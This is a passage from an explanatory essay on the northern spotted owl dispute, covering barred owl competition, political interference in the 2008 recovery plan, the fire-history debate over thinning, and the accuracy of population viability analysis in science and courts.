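The owls were also still losing some forest to logging as their numbers declined after 1994. A commenter on Zybach's article cited federal reports that logging removed about 156,000 acres of suitable habitat on federal land from 1994 to 2003, and 583,500 acres over roughly the same period on other land, which the Northwest Forest Plan did not cover. Another commenter objected that such totals combine nesting forest with places where owls only hunt, so they may exaggerate the harm.

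### What longer banding studies can measure

The early estimates were imprecise because crews had marked few owls and followed them for only a few years. Four times as much comparable data would only halve the margin of error around the 1993 estimate, narrowing the plausible range from 1–8 percent a year to about 3–6 percent.

More data of the same kind would not have settled the argument about owls that moved away. If a crew mistakes emigrants for dead birds every year, a longer study makes the survival estimate more precise but leaves it too low.

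One remedy is to work backwards as well as forwards through the banding records. Suppose a study area has 100 territorial females and 85 of them are still there a year later. If those 85 make up 90 percent of the second year's females, there are now about 94, and lambda is 0.94. The other nine are new, and it does not matter whether they hatched in the area or flew in from elsewhere. This method therefore does not require an estimate of how many young owls survive their first year, which was the weakest number in the 1991 analysis.

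This calculation applies only to the area the crews search. If the study areas have more old forest than the rest of the range, or fewer barred owls, the whole population could be doing worse. The method also fails if crews get better at finding owls and count long-standing residents as new arrivals.

### Agreeing on the analysis beforehand

The dispute over the 1991 estimate was partly about who controlled the data, since the industry biologists had taken theirs with them when they left the workshops. Anderson, Burnham and colleagues (1999) proposed a procedure for analysing evidence in natural resource disputes in *A protocol for conflict resolution in analyzing empirical data*. Their co-authors included Eric Forsman, who had urged caution about the 1991 report.

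The 1991 dispute shows why rival groups might want to commit their data to an analysis, and check it for errors, before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, a group can change the result by withdrawing its data after learning which way the analysis is going. Once the results are known, each side also has a reason to look for mistakes only in the data it dislikes.

The choice of statistical method can matter as much as the data. Gould and colleagues tested this in ecology and evolutionary biology by giving each of 174 teams one of two datasets and a question to answer. Their study, *Same data, different analysts*, is discussed in *Lets analyze how we analyze* (2025).

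The question for one dataset was how competition with siblings affected the growth of young blue tits, which are small woodland birds. Chicks with more competition grew less in 111 of the teams' results and more in 20. The other question was how grass cover affected the number of eucalyptus seedlings. Of 79 results, 15 showed a statistically significant reduction in seedlings, 11 showed a significant increase, and 53 showed no clear effect.

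Poor work does not explain all of this. Other scientists reviewed the methods, and dropping every blue tit analysis that any reviewer had called unpublishable hardly reduced the spread. A few extreme values accounted for most of the variation in effect size among the eucalyptus results, but the results still differed in direction.

In a dispute like the one over the owl, each side could therefore hire competent analysts and get the answer it wanted without anyone cheating. If the two sides agree on a method before they know the result, neither can pick the method for its answer, but they can still agree on a bad one. If everyone at the 1991 workshops had accepted the original way of estimating juvenile survival, the result would have been less controversial but just as vulnerable to error from emigration.

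Good analysis also cannot make up for weak fieldwork. Anderson, Cooch and colleagues (2003), three of whom had helped write the protocol four years earlier, made this point about their own profession in *Rigorous Science*. They complained that wildlife studies often had too few animals, no control group, or samples chosen for convenience, and wrote that "sophisticated analysis methods do not mitigate poor-quality data".

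Rival scientists also need a reason to keep meeting. *Resolving Disputes over Science in Natural Resource Agency Decisionmaking* (Ruell, Burkardt and Clark 2010), a review for two federal agencies, describes conditions that the political scientist Paul Sabatier set for such meetings. Funding should come from a neutral source or from several agencies jointly. The group should include neutral scientists as well as scientists linked to each side, decide by consensus, and meet often enough for members to learn to trust each other. If any condition is missing, a dissatisfied party can usually block the result elsewhere.

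The 1991 workshops probably did not meet the first condition, since the government paid for them while it was defending its owl plans in court. Sabatier also thought compromise was unlikely when one side preferred the status quo. Before the injunctions, the timber industry preferred it because logging continued while the experts argued. After Dwyer stopped the timber sales, the environmental groups benefited from delay.

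Ruell and colleagues add that people who disagree about values usually keep disagreeing after they settle the science. Agreeing on a rate of decline could settle whether owls were disappearing, but people could still disagree about how many mill jobs were worth giving up to slow the loss.

### How much old forest the owls needed

Zybach also challenged the claim that the owl had lost most of its habitat. His 1996 report on the Columbia River Gorge, written for a Portland law firm, concluded that owl habitat had probably never covered more than 5 or 10 percent of his study area since the 1790s. He said later research on two million acres elsewhere in western Oregon had produced similar results.

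If Zybach is right, owls survived for two centuries in places with far less suitable forest than the 21 percent Lande thought they needed. But Lande's threshold applies to a whole region within which young owls move. Two million acres in one block would be a square about 56 miles across, and the young owls that federal biologists tracked in the 1980s had travelled 15 to 28 miles on average, so owls from better forest nearby could have kept replacing those that died. Zybach's finding would undermine Lande's model only if old forest had been just as scarce across most of the owl's range. The 1990 committee estimated that there were 17.5 million acres of old forest in 1800.

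One commenter had worked for most of a decade on 200,000 acres of private timberland in Humboldt County, on the northern California coast. He recalled nearly 200 owls there, including about 80 nesting pairs, in forest with almost no old growth. That is about 2,500 acres per pair. The Dawson panel had recommended the same area per pair for northwest California, but wanted all of it to be old growth.

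This is one worker's recollection, and it does not show whether the pairs raised enough young to replace themselves. It fits the 1990 committee's view that structure matters more than age, if redwood forests develop that structure early. Forsman's finding that owls lived almost exclusively in old growth described the owls he tracked in Oregon well but applied poorly to the California coast.

### The barred owl in Lande's equation

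The early habitat model's most important omission was the barred owl. According to Zybach, the species reached Montana in the 1920s and was interbreeding with spotted owls in western Oregon and Washington by 1975, ten years before Lande drafted his paper. By the time of Judge Frye's 1989 ruling, Bureau of Land Management biologists had reported that barred owls were displacing spotted owls in some places.

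Adding a competitor to Lande's equation shows how much it could matter. In the original version, the share of the region that is both suitable and vacant must equal c, the amount young owls need to find a home. Suppose that barred owls hold a share b of the suitable territories and keep spotted owls out of them. The equation becomes

h(1 − b − p) = c

where h is the share of the region with suitable forest and p is the share of that forest occupied by spotted owls. The table uses Lande's figures, with h at 38 percent and c at 21 percent, and invented values for b.

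| Suitable territories held by barred owls | Occupied by spotted owls | Spotted owl pairs, compared with no barred owls | Suitable forest needed to restore the original number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 100% | 38% of the region |
| 10% | 34% | 77% | 42% |
| 20% | 24% | 55% | 48% |
| 30% | 14% | 32% | 54% |
| 44% | 0% | 0% | 68% |

In this model, a barred owl territory has the same effect as a clear-cut of the same size, because each eliminates one pair of spotted owls in the long run. Spotted owls could therefore disappear from a region where logging had stopped.

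The same arithmetic is a reason to keep protecting forest. If barred owls hold a fifth of the territories, the extinction threshold rises from 21 percent of the region to about 27 percent. A plan that left only as much forest as spotted owls would need without barred owls would then be inadequate.

The extension is crude. Barred owls may take the best territories first, or share some forest with spotted owls. They may also kill or weaken spotted owls, which would raise c by leaving fewer young birds to search for a home. Lande's 44 percent occupancy came from counts in real forests, so if barred owls already held some of the empty sites, he overestimated how much vacant forest the young birds needed.

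Lande could not have estimated b reliably in 1985, when hardly anyone was counting barred owls. But he had argued that his errors probably made the spotted owl's prospects look better than they were, and the omission of barred owls supports that argument. Barred owls were a bigger problem for the 1990 committee's forecast that the population would level off, because that forecast depended on the reserves remaining available to spotted owls once the logging stopped.

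### How removal could test the explanation

Falling spotted owl numbers and rising barred owl numbers in the same forests do not show that one caused the other. Logging and weather also changed over those years, and barred owls might have moved into places that spotted owls had already abandoned. *Rigorous Science* discussed putting warning labels on papers whose methods could not establish cause.

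Removing barred owls from some areas and leaving them in others is a much stronger test. Suppose, hypothetically, that spotted owls are declining by 6 percent a year in two similar areas, and researchers remove the barred owls from one. Over the next few years, the decline slows to 1 percent a year there and speeds up to 8 percent in the untouched area. The benefit of removal is the difference between the two areas, 7 percentage points a year. Comparing only the first area before and after removal would give 5 points, because it would miss that conditions were getting worse.

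Researchers need several pairs of areas, because a fire or disease outbreak could affect only one area in a pair. They should choose at random which area in each pair to clear of barred owls. Otherwise they might favour places where spotted owls already had the best prospects.

Researchers also have to account for changes in how often spotted owls answer calls. If spotted owls answer less often when barred owls are nearby, crews will hear more spotted owls after barred owls are removed, even if the number of spotted owls has not changed. By searching repeatedly for marked birds, crews can distinguish an owl that has started answering from one that has just arrived.

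Even if spotted owls recover after barred owls are removed, they may still need old forest. To separate the effects of barred owls from those of forest loss, researchers would have to remove barred owls both from areas with plenty of old forest and from areas with little. If spotted owls recovered only in the areas with plenty, they would need both barred owl removal and forest protection.

### Objections to killing barred owls

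Zybach's most basic objection was that spotted and barred owls might be a single species, since they can interbreed and produce young, and that if so, there would be no reason to protect either. A commenter replied that different species often interbreed, and that the answer would make little legal difference. The Endangered Species Act defines "species" to include subspecies and distinct populations of vertebrates. The northern spotted owl is a subspecies, so the government never had to show that it was a separate species in the zoological sense.

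Zybach also asked whether killing barred owls interfered with natural selection, in which a better adapted bird was replacing another. One reader suggested that people might have caused the barred owl's spread by changing the landscape as they settled the West. Zybach answered that people are part of nature and have always helped other species spread.

Whether settlers caused the barred owl's spread does not settle what to do. Even if the spread was entirely natural, people could still decide to keep the spotted owl. If settlers did cause it, their descendants have some responsibility for the result, but the barred owls that would be shot had no part in it. Someone who cares mainly about preserving species may accept killing many common birds to save a rare one, but a person who thinks each owl's life matters equally has little reason to, especially if the killing has to continue for decades.

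Barred owl removal would probably have to continue. The pest-control calculation behind Lande's model works if no pests arrive from elsewhere, but barred owls live across much of North America, so new birds would keep entering any removal area. If 40 settled in an area each year, hunters would have to kill about 40 a year just to keep the number steady.

Zybach asked whether this was practical and how much it would cost. Agencies could answer him by starting with a few areas and setting a date to decide whether to continue. Ruell and colleagues describe this approach, called adaptive management, as a way to act before the science is certain and revise the decision as results come in. The agencies would need to state in advance how much spotted owl survival had to improve to justify killing more barred owls, and be willing to stop if it improved less than that.

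## Recovery plans, critical habitat and the dispute over fire, 2006 to 2021

After listing a species, the Fish and Wildlife Service normally writes a recovery plan, which names the main threats and sets out what would have to change before the species could come off the list. The Service published a draft plan for the owl in 1992 but never finished it, because the Northwest Forest Plan seemed to make it unnecessary. It resumed work on a recovery plan in 2006, under President George W. Bush. The lawsuits continued, and both sides now also fought over the wording of the government's scientific documents.

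In 2003 Earthjustice obtained a memo in which timber executives listed what they wanted from the administration, according to Crosscut's *Northwest forests, spotted owls at risk*, an article sympathetic to the conservation groups. The executives wanted weaker habitat protection for the owl, no protection for old growth on Bureau of Land Management land in southern Oregon and northern California, and no more surveys for rare species before logging. They aimed to raise federal timber sales to the 1.1 billion board feet a year that the agencies had forecast in 1994.

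The administration also settled several lawsuits on terms that suited the plaintiffs. One settlement led to a new review of the owl's status, which environmental groups expected officials to use as a reason to take the owl off the list. The reviewers instead concluded that the owl was worse off than previously thought. Scientists had predicted in 1994 that the population would fall by 1 percent a year, which would remove about 10 percent of the owls over ten years. The average decline was close to 4 percent a year, or about 34 percent over ten years. Between the Columbia River and the Canadian border it was more than 7 percent a year, or about 52 percent over ten years. The average should not have been a complete surprise, since the government's own estimate from banded owls in December 1993 was 4.5 percent a year.

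### The instructions to the drafting team

Another settlement required the Service to write the recovery plan. In testimony for *The Endangered Species Act* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2011), a Service official said that the Service usually chooses a team of experts on the species and on land use, publishes the team's draft for public comment and outside review, and has a regional director approve the final version.

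According to Crosscut, the owl team had so little time that it had to ignore the previous 15 years of research. The team identified past habitat loss, continuing habitat loss and the barred owl as the three main threats. Officials in Washington then told the team to separate the recovery plan from the Northwest Forest Plan, add a second option and name the barred owl as the main threat.

Dominick DellaSala, an ecologist on the team, told the House Committee on Natural Resources in 2007 about a memo containing some of these instructions. It directed the team to give top priority to the barred owl alone and to "summarize the habitat threats discussion into less than a page". The committee's hearing record, *Endangered Species Act Implementation* (2007), also includes a set of options, dated October 2006, for the owl plan.

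Officials decided for the team that the barred owl would rank as the top threat, and they limited the discussion of habitat to a page regardless of the evidence. The barred owl was a serious threat, and an independent team might reasonably have ranked it first. But the officials intervened earlier in the process than managers had in 1987, when biologists were at least able to write their status review before managers altered it.

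Old forest is no less important when spotted owls compete with barred owls. In an opinion article for The Scientist, DellaSala cited a study in which spotted owls were most likely to disappear after barred owls arrived if there was little old growth around the nest. He also told Crosscut that spotted owls had declined faster outside the forests covered by the Northwest Forest Plan than inside them. This comparison is weaker evidence because the forests may differ in other ways, including their number of barred owls.

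Outside reviewers condemned the draft, and the administration appointed a new committee to revise it. The Wildlife Society, the Society for Conservation Biology's North American section and the American Ornithologists' Union also criticised the final plan. The last two groups acknowledged that the Service had removed the worst misrepresentations of the owl's biology, but wrote that the plan "retains many of the management guidelines derived from them".

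DellaSala was president of the Society for Conservation Biology's North American section by 2012. The society therefore had some connection to the dispute, though this does not show that he took part in the society's review.

### The Inspector General's findings

Julie MacDonald, a deputy assistant secretary at the Interior Department who had trained as an engineer, became the best-known official in the affair. In early 2007 the department's Inspector General reported that she had reshaped scientific documents and bullied field staff. According to Kim's *House Hearing Asks Interior* (2007), he concluded that she had broken no law but had violated federal rules, partly by giving nonpublic information to outside groups. She resigned that spring.

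The Service agreed to re-examine decisions on only eight species. Earthjustice objected in *Former Wildlife Official a "Blemish" to Interior Department Integrity* that the spotted owl was not one of them. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who had asked for a wider review, turned to the Inspector General, who published a second report in December 2008.

The Interior Department's inspector general examined 20 decisions about endangered species and concluded that MacDonald's influence had potentially jeopardised 13 of them, in a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Report finds endangered species decisions tainted by politics*. The total is 15 if it includes decisions that other officials may have compromised, according to *Wyden-Requested IG Report on Interior Corruption Uncovers "Contempt for the Public Trust"* (2008), from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

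The Inspector General concluded that MacDonald, alone or with others, had "potentially jeopardized the decisional process" behind the owl's recovery plan. The finding concerns how officials produced the plan, not which of its statements were wrong. MacDonald left before the Service finished the plan in 2008, so she cannot be responsible for everything the scientific societies disliked in the final version.

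MacDonald's defenders said she had been doing her job. Lynn Scarlett, the deputy interior secretary, told Congress that MacDonald's edits were meant to ensure quality. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a property-rights group, argued in *New Inspector General Report on Julie MacDonald et al* (2008) that she and the Service's staff had simply disagreed about policy. It noted that the Inspector General had described "an enormous policy void" over how officials should use the discretion the Act gave them. The foundation was one of the groups to which MacDonald had given nonpublic information.

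Craig Manson, MacDonald's former supervisor, told Congress in 2011 that people often mistook ordinary supervision for political interference. He also questioned the investigators' motives, because they first approached him two years after he left the department. But Manson left at the end of 2005, before the owl team began work, so his defence does not cover the instructions the team received.

The foundation was right that some of these decisions were matters of policy. The Act lets the interior secretary leave areas out of critical habitat, for example, and the Service's own policy is to minimise the social and economic costs of recovery plans. Officials could have accepted the team's list of threats and openly chosen a cheaper plan. Telling the team which threat to rank first was different, because the ranking was a scientific judgement the Service had appointed it to make.

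### Critical habitat in 2008 and 2012

The Service used the recovery plan to draw a new map of critical habitat in 2008. The map covered 5.3 million acres, down from 6.9 million in 1992 and nearly 2 million fewer than the Northwest Forest Plan protected, at least on paper. The Inspector General found that one Interior official, Randal Bowman, had promoted an "unwritten policy to exclude as many areas as practicable" from critical habitat, though the quoted passage gives no figure for how much owl habitat this removed.

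At the 2007 hearing, Representative Peter DeFazio of Oregon warned that the administration was repeating the mistakes of the first President Bush, whose favours to the timber industry had led the courts to halt federal logging. A timber group challenged the 2008 map in court in Washington, D.C., and conservation groups joined the case. Before the judge could rule on the science, the Obama administration told the court about the Inspector General's findings and asked to send both the map and the recovery plan back to the Service, which issued a new plan in 2011 and a new map in 2012.

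| Designation | Million acres | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 6.9 | Drawn after Judge Zilly ruled that the Service could not delay |
| 2008 | 5.3 | The Bush administration's recovery plan |
| Draft, March 2012 | about 13.8 | The revised recovery plan, with state and private land |
| Final, 2012 | 9.6 | The revised recovery plan, without most state and private land |

Crosscut reported that the final 2012 map was almost 90 percent larger than the 2008 map, but by these acreages the increase was 81 percent.

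Kristin Boyles, an Earthjustice attorney, said federal staff had told her privately that people "just go crazy" when the government designates state or private land as critical habitat. Leaving that land out harmed the owl less than one would expect from the acreage. On private land, the designation matters mainly when the owner needs a federal permit, and the Act's ban on harming a listed animal applies with or without it.

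### When thinning would help the owl

The larger map left open which activities would be allowed inside it. In both the Bush and Obama recovery plans, the Service called for "active management" of owl habitat, which in the drier forests meant thinning. Crews cut mainly smaller trees, so that a fire has less fuel and is less likely to reach the canopy. But owls favour dense, layered forest, so thinning meant to protect their habitat from fire can also damage it.

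Whether the trade is worthwhile depends partly on how often severe fire would occur without thinning. Ecologists express this as a rotation, the time it would take severe fire to burn an area as large as the whole forest. If severe fire burns 5 percent of a forest in 30 years, the rotation is 600 years.

Suppose crews thin a fifth of the owl habitat in a region and owls stop using that part, but the thinning halves the share of the remaining habitat that burns severely. The table shows the habitat lost over 30 years, counting severely burned forest as lost.

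| Severe-fire rotation | Habitat lost without thinning | Habitat lost with thinning |
|---|---|---|
| 600 years | 5% | 22% |
| 150 years | 20% | 28% |
| 60 years | 50% | 40% |

Under these assumptions, thinning helps only if the fire rotation is shorter than about 90 years. The case for thinning would be stronger if crews worked mostly outside owl habitat or cut so lightly that owls stayed. It would be weaker if owls could use burned forest, or if thinning did little to stop the largest fires, as some scientists suspected.

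DellaSala thought the threat from fire was small. He and other ecologists had reported in *Conservation Biology* in 2009 that fires in the dry parts of the owl's range were not becoming more severe, and that old forest was growing back much faster than fire removed it. Their fire records began in the 1980s and covered at most about thirty years, and one or two extreme fire seasons could change a trend that short. Regrowth also does not make fire harmless, because young forest would mature in any case and there would be more owl habitat if the older stands had not burned.

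### How often dry forests used to burn severely

The traditional case for thinning is based on the view that frequent small fires once killed young trees in dry pine and mixed-conifer forests but spared the large ones, leaving open stands. After a huge fire in 1910, the government began putting fires out aggressively. Trees filled the gaps, and fires that once stayed near the ground could now kill whole stands. If this account is right, thinning restores something like the original forest.

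Odion, Hanson, DellaSala and eight colleagues (2014) challenged this view in *Examining Historical and Current Mixed-Severity Fire Regimes in Ponderosa Pine and Mixed-Conifer*. They used studies of past fires across large areas of western North America, along with stand ages from the Forest Service's national inventory. They reasoned that if fires had rarely killed the large trees, old trees should dominate most stands that people had never managed. Instead, many stands seemed to date from 1810 to 1889, and fewer from after 1930. They concluded that severe fire had been common before the government suppressed it, and that thinning might create an unnatural forest and remove the dense stands that spotted owls need.

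Two years later, *Average Stand Age from Forest Inventory Plots Does Not Describe Historical Fire* (Stevens, Safford and colleagues, 2016) argued that the inventory could not support this conclusion. Its 18 authors included Jerry Franklin, one of the "Gang of Four" and a member of Clinton's 1993 team. The paper explained that inventory crews calculate a stand's age from the most common size of tree in the canopy. If medium trees make up half the canopy, and much larger trees in two size classes make up the other half, crews in the Pacific states use only the medium trees. A stand with many 300-year-old trees could therefore have an official age of 120.

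Stevens and colleagues re-analysed 1,472 of the original 2,137 plots, looking for trees at least 28 percent older than the stand's official age. They measured these trees' share of the basal area, the combined cross-section of all the trunks in a plot. If a severe fire had started the stand, few older trees would have survived it. But older trees made up more than 10 percent of the basal area in 58 percent of plots, and more than 30 percent in 32 percent of plots.

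Odion, Hanson and colleagues replied in *Areas of Agreement and Disagreement Regarding Ponderosa Pine and Mixed Conifer Forest* (2016), using the same results to defend their conclusion. They had defined a severe fire as one that kills at least 70 percent of the basal area, and 68 percent of the plots were consistent with that definition. Even under the 90 percent threshold that Stevens and colleagues preferred, 42 percent of the plots were consistent with severe fire.

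They also pointed out that the survivors had kept growing. In their example, five trees that survived a fire have 3.5 times as much basal area a century later, which makes the fire look less deadly than it was. The objection is fair, but the correction is probably smaller than 3.5 because the estimate depends on the older trees' share of the total basal area. If the plot's total is now twice what it was before the fire, their share is only 1.75 times too high. Older trees that have died since the fire bias the estimate the other way.

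Both teams agreed that young trees can also take hold in a run of wet years, so a plot that is consistent with severe fire may never have had one. Odion and colleagues answered that new stands became much rarer after fire suppression began, which suggests that fire had been starting them. But a tree that sprouted after 1930 had at most about 80 years to reach the main canopy, so the way crews assign ages may explain part of the drop.

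Stevens and colleagues also compared tree ages with fire records at sites where trees had taken hold without a severe fire. Odion and colleagues objected that these sites were up to a kilometre from the inventory plots, and that researchers had mostly chosen them for their lack of severe fires. Such sites can show that a new generation of trees can start without severe fire, but not how often this happened in the 2,137 plots.

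Stand age is therefore poor evidence for how common severe fire used to be. Most of the 2014 paper's results came from other sources, so this does not refute the whole paper. By 2016 both teams accepted that severe fire had been a natural part of these forests, but they disagreed about how much there had been and how large the burned patches were.

Much of this evidence came from places with no northern spotted owls. Only 235 of the original plots, or 11 percent, were in the two regions that overlap the owl's range, the Klamath region and the area that included the eastern Cascades. Nearly two thirds were in the northern Rockies. Another 141 were on the western side of the Sierra Nevada, where a different subspecies, the California spotted owl, lives. The share of plots with many older trees was similar in the two regions with northern spotted owls, so the criticism of the stand-age method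 applies there too.

Baker (2015) compared rates of severe fire from 1984 to 2012 with historical rates across 63 million acres of dry western forest, and concluded that recent rates were within or below the historical range. Baker was also an author of the 2014 paper, so this was not an independent confirmation.

Even if he is right, a natural rate of fire may no longer be safe for the owl, because much less habitat is left. By the 1990 committee's estimates, a fire that destroyed 100,000 acres of habitat would have taken 0.6 percent of the total in 1800 and 1.4 percent in 1990.

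### Owls in burned forest

The history of fire would matter less if spotted owls did well after severe fires. DellaSala wrote in The Scientist that researchers had found owls nesting in burned old forest and hunting in burned shrubby areas, particularly in the southern part of their range. He gave no numbers and did not say whether the studies followed northern or California spotted owls. A result from the Sierra Nevada might not hold in the Cascades, where the owls are a different subspecies and may depend on different prey.

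Hunting in burned brush shows that an owl can find food there, but the owl may still need unburned forest nearby for its nest. A pair that stays after a fire is better evidence that owls can live in burned forest, but, as with the owls found in second growth, the pair may not be raising enough young to replace itself.

Logging after the fire makes the results harder to interpret. DellaSala said that owls immediately abandon nesting territories if loggers remove the burned trees. If he is right, comparing burned territories with unburned ones could make fire appear responsible for losses that logging caused. Suppose owls remain in 80 percent of unburned territories, 70 percent of territories that burned but were not logged, and 30 percent of those that burned and were then logged. If half the burned territories had been logged, owls would remain in 50 percent of burned territories overall.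 Fire would seem to cause a drop of 30 percentage points, although fire alone caused a drop of 10.

To avoid this, researchers would need to follow marked owls before and after fires, separate logged territories from unlogged ones, and count young as well as adults. They would also need to study thinned forest the same way. According to Crosscut, no research had shown by 2012 that thinning benefits owls.

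### Claims about motive

Most of the argument between the two groups of fire ecologists was about methods. Odion and colleagues accused Stevens and colleagues of citing "a biased selection of studies" because many came from small areas of old growth, which had by definition escaped severe fire for centuries. Other researchers can check this by looking at where the studies took place.

DellaSala went further in The Scientist, writing that the Service had proposed thinning "under the pretense that fires are getting worse", partly because of pressure from the timber industry and its allies in Congress. The industry did want more logging, but that does not show that the Service's concern about fire was insincere. Many forest scientists shared that concern, and Stevens and colleagues gave evidence for the view of forest history behind it.

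Either side could have questioned the other's independence. Several of Stevens's co-authors worked for the Forest Service, which carries out thinning. DellaSala worked for the Geos Institute and Chad Hanson for the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group. These jobs are a reason to check the work carefully, but they don't settle whether an inventory crew's estimate of stand age can be used to tell when a forest last burned.

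DellaSala had much better evidence for his complaint about the 2006 recovery plan than for the one in his article about thinning. On the recovery plan, he could quote a memo with instructions to the scientists on what to conclude, and the Inspector General later found that officials had interfered. He quoted no such instructions in the article.

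## How viability analysis fared with scientists and courts afterwards

Boyce, the timber industry's witness in Portland, soon reviewed viability analysis in *Population Viability Analysis* (1992), written for the *Annual Review of Ecology and Systematics*. By the end of the decade, biologists were widely using the method to estimate extinction risks and compare ways of managing threatened species.

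Several ecologists doubted the forecasts of viability analysis, mainly because hardly anyone had checked them against what later happened to real populations. These doubts had legal consequences. Brook, O'Grady and colleagues reported in *Predictive accuracy of population viability analysis in conservation biology* (2000) that courts had rejected conclusions based on the method, and cited a 1994 hearing in New South Wales.

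### How an error in lambda grows over 50 years

One of the doubters, Donald Ludwig, asked in the title of a 1999 paper whether it was meaningful to estimate a probability of extinction. Making such an estimate is difficult even for a species as closely studied as the owl. In December 1993 the government estimated the owl's lambda, the factor by which its population changes each year, at 0.955, with a plausible range from 0.921 to 0.988.

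The table applies these three values to a hypothetical population of 2,000 pairs. In the last column, good and bad years also occur at random, raising or lowering growth by about 10 percent from its usual level.

| Lambda | Pairs after 10 years | Pairs after 50 years | Chance of falling below 50 pairs within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.988 | 1,770 | 1,090 | close to 0 |
| 0.955 | 1,260 | 200 | about 3% |
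| 0.921 | 880 | 33 | about 75% |

The most optimistic projection has twice as many owls as the most pessimistic after ten years, and 33 times as many after fifty. An official who asked for a single number would be told that the chance of near-extinction is 3 percent, although the data cannot rule out a chance of almost zero or one as high as 75 percent.

The last column also depends on how much the years vary, which a short study measures badly. A ten-year study has about a 70 percent chance of missing a disastrous winter that comes once in 30 years on average. Biologists would then underestimate the variation, and therefore the risk.

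### The test on 21 populations

Brook and colleagues carried out the first broad test of such forecasts. They found 21 small populations, either endangered or isolated, that researchers had followed for at least ten years in enough detail to build a model. Eight were populations of birds, eleven of mammals, one of reptiles and one of fish. They split each record in half and built models from the first half alone, using five common software packages. They ran each model 500 times to get a range of possible futures, then compared these with the second half of the record.

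Only one of the 21 populations died out, so the researchers could not test predictions of extinction directly and tested predictions of decline instead. For each population, they calculated the size it had a 50 percent chance of falling below. If the models were right, 10 or 11 populations should have fallen below that size. Depending on the software, 8 to 11 did. When they used the size each population had a 10 percent chance of falling below, about two should have done so, and between one and four did. The forecasts of final population size were not consistently too high or too low. The researchers concluded that the method was "surprisingly accurate, given adequate data".

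This is encouraging, but 21 populations are too few for a strict test. At the 50 percent level, any count from 7 to 14 would have passed the study's statistical test. At the 10 percent level, any count from 1 to 5 would have passed, so populations with a true risk of 20 percent would usually have looked consistent with a 10 percent forecast. The five packages mostly agreed, but they all used the same data.

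The forecasts were also fairly short. Half of a ten-year record is five years, and judging by the table, an error in lambda affects a forecast much less over five or ten years than over fifty.

Coulson, Mace and colleagues, in *The use and abuse of population viability analysis*, attributed the good result to the choice of populations. They argued that the method can predict extinction accurately only if the data are extensive and reliable, and if birth and death rates either keep varying as they did in the past or change in ways biologists can predict.

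Brook and his co-authors had already conceded much of this, writing that their result might not apply where data were scarce and that a large change in birth or death rates would make the forecasts questionable. The two groups therefore disagreed less about the method than about how often threatened species meet its conditions. Coulson's group had good reason to be doubtful, because the test could include only populations with long records. A population that died out after six years of study, for example, could not provide a ten-year record.

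The northern spotted owl met the first condition better than most species, but it failed the second because barred owls were still spreading through the forests.

Later checks of viability forecasts have had mixed results. When biologists lack local data, they often borrow birth and death rates from another population. *The Use of Surrogate Data in Demographic Population Viability Analysis*, a 2015 study of California sea lions, compared such forecasts with counts. At one colony the model predicted 4,429 females, and the count was 334. At another it predicted 375, with a range from 45 to 1,215, and the count was 1,214. That count fell within the range, but the range was too wide to be much use to a manager. Even at a colony where the researchers had mostly local data, the final count of 266 was above the predicted range of 14 to 214.

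Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. In *How Accurate Are Population Predictions?*, Ferrer, García-Macía and colleagues (2025) checked an earlier analysis that had predicted the complete extinction of the Egyptian vulture, and found that the birds had survived. They wrote that ecologists still disagree about how precise the method is, and that researchers need to check many more forecasts.

### Comparing options

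One response to these doubts was to use the method only for the easier task of comparing management options. Some biologists had argued since at least 1993 that it did not have to predict extinction precisely for this purpose. The next table extends the earlier example by assuming that protecting more forest would raise lambda by 0.02, whatever lambda's true value is.

| Lambda without the measure | Pairs after 50 years, without and with it | Chance of falling below 50 pairs, without and with it |
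|---|---|---|
| 0.988 | 1,090 and 2,980 | close to 0 in both cases |
| 0.955 | 200 and 560 | 3% and under 0.1% |
| 0.921 | 33 and 96 | 75% and 20% |

In every row, the measure leaves almost three times as many owls. Biologists could therefore say that it helps without knowing the true lambda.

Brook and colleagues objected that this is not enough, because protection costs money and officials have to decide whether the benefit is worth it. A town about to lose its mill would want to know whether the measure cuts the chance of near-extinction by 55 percentage points, as in the last row, or makes almost no difference to it, as in the first.

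The comparison also depends on which result people look at. The measure looks equally good in all three rows if they count owls, but not if they look at near-extinction. Trouillier, Meyer and colleagues (2023) wrote in *A comparison of population viability measures* that nobody had systematically explored whether different measures rank species and options in the same order. They set out to compare eight measures on more than 4,500 simulated species.

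Ranking options also requires a realistic estimate of each one's effects. A model that leaves out barred owls, for example, could rank forest protection too highly.

Good practice mostly means making these weaknesses visible. Brook and his co-authors advised analysts to try several model structures, test how much each input affects the result, and revise the model as monitoring data come in. COSEWIC, the committee that assesses threatened species in Canada, has published guidance on using the method in its status reports. For the more complex count-based models, the guidance describes simulating 1,000 to 10,000 possible futures. If the data are only an index, such as fish caught per day, analysts must correct for this or choose an extinction threshold that suits the index.

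Running more simulations cannot correct a poor estimate of lambda. In the example above, ten thousand runs with lambda set at 0.955 would put the chance of near-extinction very close to 3 percent, but the true chance could still be 75 percent.

Brook (2006) noted that the idea of a minimum viable population, a single safe number like the Forest Service's 500 pairs, had also fallen out of favour with some authors. Conservation biologists had regularly estimated such numbers, often at considerable expense, and the World Conservation Union still used fixed population sizes in one of the criteria for its Red List of threatened species.

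### The demand for field evidence

In the owl cases, the timber industry had complained that the plaintiffs' models depended on assumptions nobody had checked in the forest. By 2005, environmental groups were making the same complaint about the Forest Service, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. Blumm and Hall describe how the judges' demands grew in *Lands Council, Karuk Tribe, and the Great Environmental Divide* (2014).

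The judges first rejected a spreadsheet model of soil damage from a timber sale in Idaho because the agency had not tested the soil where it planned to log. They extended this reasoning to wildlife later in 2005, in *Ecology Center v. Austin*. The Forest Service wanted to thin and burn old growth in the Lolo National Forest and expected the species there to benefit. Its evidence included a report that two kinds of woodpecker had used treated forest. The judges compared the agency to a company that sells a drug without a clinical trial.

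They also ruled that the Forest Service had not properly discussed the scientific uncertainty. In support, they quoted the Ninth Circuit's 1993 owl decision, which had upheld Judge Dwyer's ruling on Anderson and Burnham's report.

The next case concerned a different species, the flammulated owl, in northern Idaho. The Forest Service had monitored five plots, each a fifth of an acre, after logging and detected one owl from a single hoot. It concluded that logging at least maintained suitable habitat. In 2007, three judges ruled that this was too little evidence to support a new project.

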